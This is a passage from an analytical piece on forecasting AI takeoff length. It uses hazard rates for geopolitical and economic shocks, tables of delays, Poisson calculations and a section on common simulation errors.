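| All takeoffs | 100% | 16% | 50% |

The 5 percent rate suits a forecaster who worries about only one kind of shock, such as a blockade. The 25 percent rate is a high estimate for all kinds of shock combined. Adding the earlier central rates for a blockade, an invasion, an investment crash and pandemics gives about 17 percent a year, though some of these events overlap. At that rate, about 40 percent of takeoffs would contain a shock.

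The length of takeoff matters as much as the hazard rate. A shock is more likely during a seven-year takeoff at 5 percent a year than during a nine-month takeoff at 25 percent a year. Using only the median length, two years, would lower the estimate of overall risk in the high case from 50 percent to 39 percent.

The next step is to add delays to the forecast. The figures below are judgments based on the earlier cases and on the assumption that one shock in four is severe. They apply to a shock about halfway through takeoff.

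| Length without shocks | Delay from an ordinary shock | Delay from a severe shock |
|---|---|---|
| 9 months | 3 months | 6 months |
| 2 years | 8 months | 18 months |
| 7 years | 1 year | 3 years |

The eight-month figure is the earlier central estimate for a one-year production halt when a milestone is a year away. The three-year figure represents an invasion of Taiwan. Suppose chip production fell by 95 percent and took five years to recover. A milestone three and a half years away would then come about two and a half years late if better software alone were enough to reach it, and later if it needed larger training runs.

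To keep the arithmetic simple, the example treats each delay as a pause during which no new shock can occur. The number of shocks then follows a Poisson distribution. At 25 percent a year, a seven-year takeoff has a 52 percent chance of at least two shocks.

| Result | No shocks | 5% a year | 25% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeoff ends within 2 years | 60% | 57% | 48% |
| Median length | 2 years | 2 years | 2 years 8 months |
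| Average length | 3.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90th percentile | 7 years | 8 years | 11 years |
| Takeoff lasts 10 years or more | 0% | 3% | 18% |

Shocks mostly lengthen takeoffs that are already slow. At shock rates of both 5 and 25 percent a year, the seven-year takeoffs account for 88 percent of the average delay, because they contain more shocks and each shock delays them longer. The median takeoff length doesn't change at the 5 percent rate. At 25 percent, it rises by eight months in a single step, because the baseline has only three possible lengths. With a smoother baseline, it would rise gradually as the shock rate increased.

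Some of these assumptions could exaggerate the tail. A rate of 25 percent for seven years assumes that the risk stays constant, but an investment crash becomes less likely once a boom has ended. Laboratories might also be better prepared for a second shock than for the first. On the other hand, further shocks could strike during a delay, and the risk of war could rise as AI improves.

The same calculation works for the years before takeoff. If takeoff is due in four years and shocks have a combined rate of 17 percent a year, 49 percent of runs contain a shock before takeoff starts. The simulation should start takeoff in each of these runs with the chips and software left after the shock, since a halt can delay takeoff but make it faster.

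### Common errors

The easiest way to find double counting is to run the simulation on the past. A forecaster can start it in 2016, with the same shock rates and growth rate it uses for the future, and compare the results with what happened by 2026. If simulated computing power grows more slowly on average than real computing power did, the growth rate may already include the shocks. One decade is a weak test for rare events, so the forecaster should also run the simulation without shocks and check the takeoff dates it produces. If they are later than the original model's dates, the baseline still includes someone's adjustment.

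Wrongly assuming that shocks are independent produces too many runs with a single shock and too few with a war and a crash in the same year. In the blockade example, only 7 percent of runs would contain both shocks, when 15 percent should. The median can still look sensible, so a forecaster needs to read some of the worst runs from beginning to end and check whether their events make sense together.

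A simulation with no recovery turns every level loss into a growth loss, so the delays it predicts are longer for later milestones. Some shocks may do permanent damage, so the simulation should draw at random whether each one does, instead of assuming that they all do. Recovery can change the results a lot. Nakamura and colleagues found that the predicted extra return on shares was ten times as large when they treated disasters as instant and permanent as when they let disasters unfold over years and partly reverse.

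If no run finishes ahead of its baseline, the simulation allows only delays. Barro made a similar choice by leaving out sudden gains, which he called "bonanzas." Adding gains as large and frequent as the losses hardly changed his results for share prices, because people value extra income less when they are already rich. That reasoning doesn't apply to takeoff dates, because a year gained offsets a year lost. Suppose one shock in five sets off a government crash program that shortens a seven-year takeoff by a year, while the rest cause the same mix of delays as before. The average delay per shock then falls from 18 months to 12, and some takeoffs end in six years or less.
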